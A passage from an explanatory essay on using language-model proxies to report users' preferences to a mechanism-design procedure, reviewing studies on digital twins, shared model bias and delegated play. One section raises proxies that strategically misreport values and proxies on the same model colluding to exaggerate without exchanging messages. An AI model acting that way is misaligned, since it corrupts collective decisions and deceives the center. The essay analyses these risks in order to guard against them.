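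*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how universities assign courses. In the existing system, students score courses on a form and often make mistakes. In the new system, each student also writes one description of what they want, and an AI proxy uses it to answer about 300 questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. This raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% compared with the form alone. When students answered 20 such questions themselves, the gain was 14.2%.

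The proxies chose the right schedule only about 72% of the time, but the center's learning method allows for wrong answers. To see how much accuracy matters, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the language model with simulated proxies that made mistakes at random:

| Share of correct answers | Change in the value of a student's schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
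| 55% | −14.2% |

Real mistakes are less random. A proxy that wrongly concludes a student likes early classes will repeat that mistake in every answer about early classes. The students were also simulated, and every course had unlimited seats, so the experiment tested how well the center learned preferences but not how it handled competition for seats.

Proxies have already represented real people on Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. In each discussion it joins, the agent writes an opinion, may draft a group statement, and ranks everyone's drafts. Users who let their agent choose its discussions have no further work to do. When the paper was written, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

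It is less clear whether the results match what users want. Low and colleagues had two language models, rather than the users, judge the winning statements based on the agents' stored profiles and opinions. They also found that opinions written without the user were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 compared with 0.649, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents fill gaps in their knowledge of a user with the model's typical answer.

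### How well a model can know one person

The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Given the transcripts and the participants' answers to other survey questions, the model correctly predicted 72.8% of their answers to a survey of social attitudes. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. A model given only their demographics correctly predicted 60.4%, about the same as always choosing the most common answer.

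Much shorter interviews would do nearly as well, since accuracy with interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript. But in five economic games played for real money, the simulations were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. This is a concern for planning procedures because they ask people to make trade-offs rather than state opinions.

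In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. Its predictions scored 74.8% for closeness to the real answers, compared with 73.4% for a model given no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. The average correlation between predicted and real answers was only 0.20, so the model was poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. Newer models didn't do better overall.

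In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report a much higher correlation of 0.59 for 500 Germans, and a best closeness score of 78.8%. But they took both the background information and the test questions from the same long-running household survey, so many of the test questions may have been similar to the background information. Most users have never discussed an AI's refusal policy, so the lower correlation may be a better guide to how well proxies would answer for them on that topic.

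A proxy can score high on accuracy even if its answers reflect little about its user. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about predicting personality, where many models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. An operator should compare each proxy's accuracy with that of a proxy given no information about the person.

### What happens to unusual people

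Proxies also make people look more alike than they are. Peng and colleagues found less variation among the simulated answers than among the real ones for 154 of 164 outcomes. The simulated answers were closer to those from simulations given only a person's demographics than to the person's own answers, so differences within a demographic group partly disappeared. Park and colleagues reduced the problem by giving simulations richer information. Their best Claude-based simulations had 87% of the real spread, up from 70% with demographics alone.

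This flattening can reverse a decision. Imagine that a stricter refusal policy is worth $1 a month to each of 90 users and costs each of 10 others $12 a month. The total is −$30, so the center should reject it. If every proxy reports a value halfway between its user's true value and the typical $1, the 10 others appear to lose only $5.50 each. The total becomes +$35, and the center adopts the policy.

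Proxies may also represent some groups better than others. In Peng and colleagues' study, proxies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Park and colleagues found that when proxies had rich information, their accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's consistency in repeating their own answers did. So better interviews may narrow these gaps, but an operator can't assume they will.

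### Why more proxies don't remove a shared bias

If the center needs only an average, mistakes about individuals may not matter. Suppose each proxy's report of what another check is worth is off by a random amount, typically $2. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of n reports is typically $2/√n. Now suppose every proxy also overstates the value by 50 cents because they all run on the same model. The typical error becomes

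√(0.50² + 2²/n).

| Proxies | Independent errors only | With a shared bias of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.63 | $0.81 |
| 100 | $0.20 | $0.54 |
| 1,000 | $0.06 | $0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.002 | $0.50 |

The shared part of the error can be large. Peng and colleagues found that the average simulated answer differed from the average real one by 0.35 standard deviations. They note that this is about as inaccurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. In Park and colleagues' best simulations with Claude, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. By the same reasoning, a million of these proxies would estimate an average opinion about as well as 40 randomly chosen people answering for themselves.

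Peng and colleagues' simulations also gave answers that were more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that used proxies to ask how its AI should behave might therefore get answers that are too favorable to AI.

Using models from several companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

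p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, they would share 4% of mistakes by chance. With a correlation of 0.36, they share 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those average correlations within and between model families when they read 15 models' judgments from the models' internal activity. Shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the judgments and rose slightly with another. These tests used factual claims, and people's preferences may be different. But on Habermolt, agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, gave opinions as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents.

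### Proxies that plan for their users

A proxy can also change whether honesty is the best strategy. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ana gained most in the first round of the MDP procedure by reporting $3.75 when another check was worth $6 to her. A person might not find this number, but a proxy could calculate it and simulate the remaining rounds before each answer. Procedures that make honesty best only for people who look one round ahead would then lose that guarantee. As with far-sighted people, the plan could still end up close to efficient, but the center would have little influence over who gains.

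Coordination between proxies would be a greater danger, because two proxies that run on the same model could predict each other's answers and exaggerate together without exchanging messages. Laffont and Maskin's theorem rules out a smooth, efficient procedure that resists every colluding group. Treating colluders as one unit won't help if most users have the same provider.

Proxies could nevertheless improve procedures in which honesty is already the best strategy. Many students in Healy's experiments lied under such rules, although lying gained them nothing. According to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), matching rules of this kind work even better with AI agents than with people. The paper suggests publishing explanations of the rules for the agents to draw on.

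### Proxies that must be honest

An operator who controls the proxies could instead program them to report exactly what their users told them. The convergence proofs would then apply again, but only to the preferences people reported to their proxies. Hurwicz's impossibility result still holds because people can lie to such a proxy, which is the machine from the revelation principle.

The checking example shows how costly this can be. Each person tells their proxy what the first check is worth, and the proxy reports $1 less for each further check. Each person gets an equal share of the surplus, and the procedure runs to completion.

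| What people tell their proxies | Checks | Ana's monthly gain | Ben's and Chloe's monthly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth: $6, $5 and $4 | 3 | $4.50 | $4.50 each |
| Ana says $2.40, and the others are honest | 1.8 | $8.10 | $1.62 each |
| Everyone does what is best given the others: $4, $3 and $2 | 1 | $2.50 | $2.50 each |

Fujigaki and Sato's procedure, which made honesty the best choice in each round, gives the same results. It changes only the procedure's speed, and a person who instructs a proxy once is choosing reports for the whole process. When people misreport to the MDP procedure round by round, they only slow it down. A lie in a proxy's instructions leads to a worse outcome because it stays there throughout, so the procedure stops at an inefficient plan.

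With VCG payments, people would do best by being honest with such a proxy, but the operator would again have trouble balancing its budget. Letting people change their instructions between rounds would restore the incentives of the original procedure, if they came back to do so.

Dube (2026) proves in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that, in general, the most a person can gain by misleading a proxy is the difference between what it achieves for them when they are honest and the best result they could have steered it to. Honesty is therefore best exactly when no other instructions would get the person a better result. A proxy that calculates the best lie for Ana meets this condition in the MDP procedure. She can safely tell it the truth, that a check is worth $6 to her, and it will report $3.75 to the center. The operator gets people to be honest with their proxies, but the center still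 receives false reports.

Restrictions on proxies can give people another reason to lie. In one of Dube's experiments, language models bid for clients in an auction where the winner pays their own bid and the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. A client who values the item at $200 does best by bidding $100. But a safety rule cuts the part of any bid above $40 by 60%, so the client's bid becomes $64. If the client claims a value of $380, the model bids $190, the rule reduces this to $100, and the client's expected gain rises from about $29 to $33. With all 25 models tested, clients could gain by inflating their values.

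Dube proves that if a restriction keeps people from getting their best result when they describe themselves honestly, but lets them get it by describing themselves differently, then honesty is no longer optimal. An operator who wants to limit proxies' claims should therefore have each proxy choose the best answer within the limit instead of altering its answer afterward. People then have no reason to mislead the proxy, though some can no longer get the result they would like most.

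### Who has to be trusted

If the operator runs the proxies, users have to trust it with everything they tell the proxies. The rounds were partly meant to keep the center from learning so much. An operator could use the interviews to see how much each person would pay, then keep more of the gain for itself. It could also adjust the proxies slightly toward the plan it prefers. Dube assumes that the platform follows its published rules and leaves open how anyone could certify that a proxy is loyal.

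If people bring their own proxies, they have to trust the companies that supply them, and the center has to expect strategic answers. An independent organization could run the proxies under published rules and withhold the interviews from the operator. Users would still have to trust that organization, but it would have less to gain from a particular refusal policy.

Model updates create another problem, because a new version may answer the same instructions differently. Dube proposes that the platform use a sample of cases to estimate the most anyone could gain by misleading their proxy. The platform would publish this estimate for each version and test again once accumulated changes are large enough to make the estimate unreliable.

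### Comparing proxies with the people they represent

The most direct way to test the proxies is to ask some users the same questions. In the example with a shared bias of 50 cents, an operator could ask 400 randomly chosen users what another check is worth to them. The average difference between their answers and their proxies' answers would give the bias to within about 10 cents, and the operator could then use it to correct the average across all users' proxies.

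Combining the two sources can also reduce the number of people the operator has to ask. Gudiño-Rosero used data from Brazilians who chose between policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programs, and found that adding a model's predictions to a sample of people gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. The best combination multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between real and predicted answers. 400 people's answers therefore become as informative as about 610 people's when the correlation is 0.59, but only about 417 people's when it is 0.20.

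The operator should choose the questions after the proxies have answered, and include some close to the final plan, where mistakes are most likely to change the result. It should also ask some people the same question twice, since a proxy can't be expected to match a person's answers more closely than those answers match each other. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 members of a group that makes up 5% of users, so small groups need larger samples. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares simulated and reported votes both person by person and group by group. Both comparisons are necessary, because a group's simulated total can be right even when many of its members' simulated votes are wrong.

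Another check doesn't require people's time. Gorbett and colleagues test models with pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An operator could ask a proxy whether Ana prefers the strict policy to the lenient one, and later whether she prefers the lenient one. If it says yes both times, one of the answers is wrong. But a proxy that consistently misunderstands Ana will pass this check.

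Language models are a poor substitute for people in these comparisons. When Low and colleagues had two models judge how well group statements represented Habermolt's agents, one chose a particular type of statement over the standard version 26% of the time, and the other did so 87% of the time. Zaghouani cites 2,000 expert evaluations showing that AI judges consistently overrate models' responses, and recommends human raters.

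### Asking people to approve the result

An operator can't rely on people to correct their proxies. Habermolt lets users edit anything their agent has written, and emails them weekly about the recent action most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of 91 users whose agents the site hosted had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. A correction also changes only what the agent does in future discussions, so its earlier opinions on similar topics stay the same. An operator should therefore rerun the procedure after important corrections, and shouldn't assume that users who make no corrections approve of what their agents wrote.

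Before a plan takes effect, the operator can ask a random sample of users to vote on it. If 60% of 400 people approve, the share among all users is probably between 55% and 65%. Each person should see what the plan would do in a few specific cases and how their proxy answered the questions that most affected the plan. They should also be able to say that the plan would make them worse off, so that the operator can notice a small group's serious objection even when most people approve.

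If the only choice is between the new plan and the current one, voting honestly is each person's best strategy, and the operator doesn't need to use payments or make assumptions about people's foresight. But if a rejected plan leads to another proposal, someone who likes the plan might vote against it, hoping for a better one. The operator should therefore announce in advance that a rejection keeps the current policy in place, at least for a fixed period.
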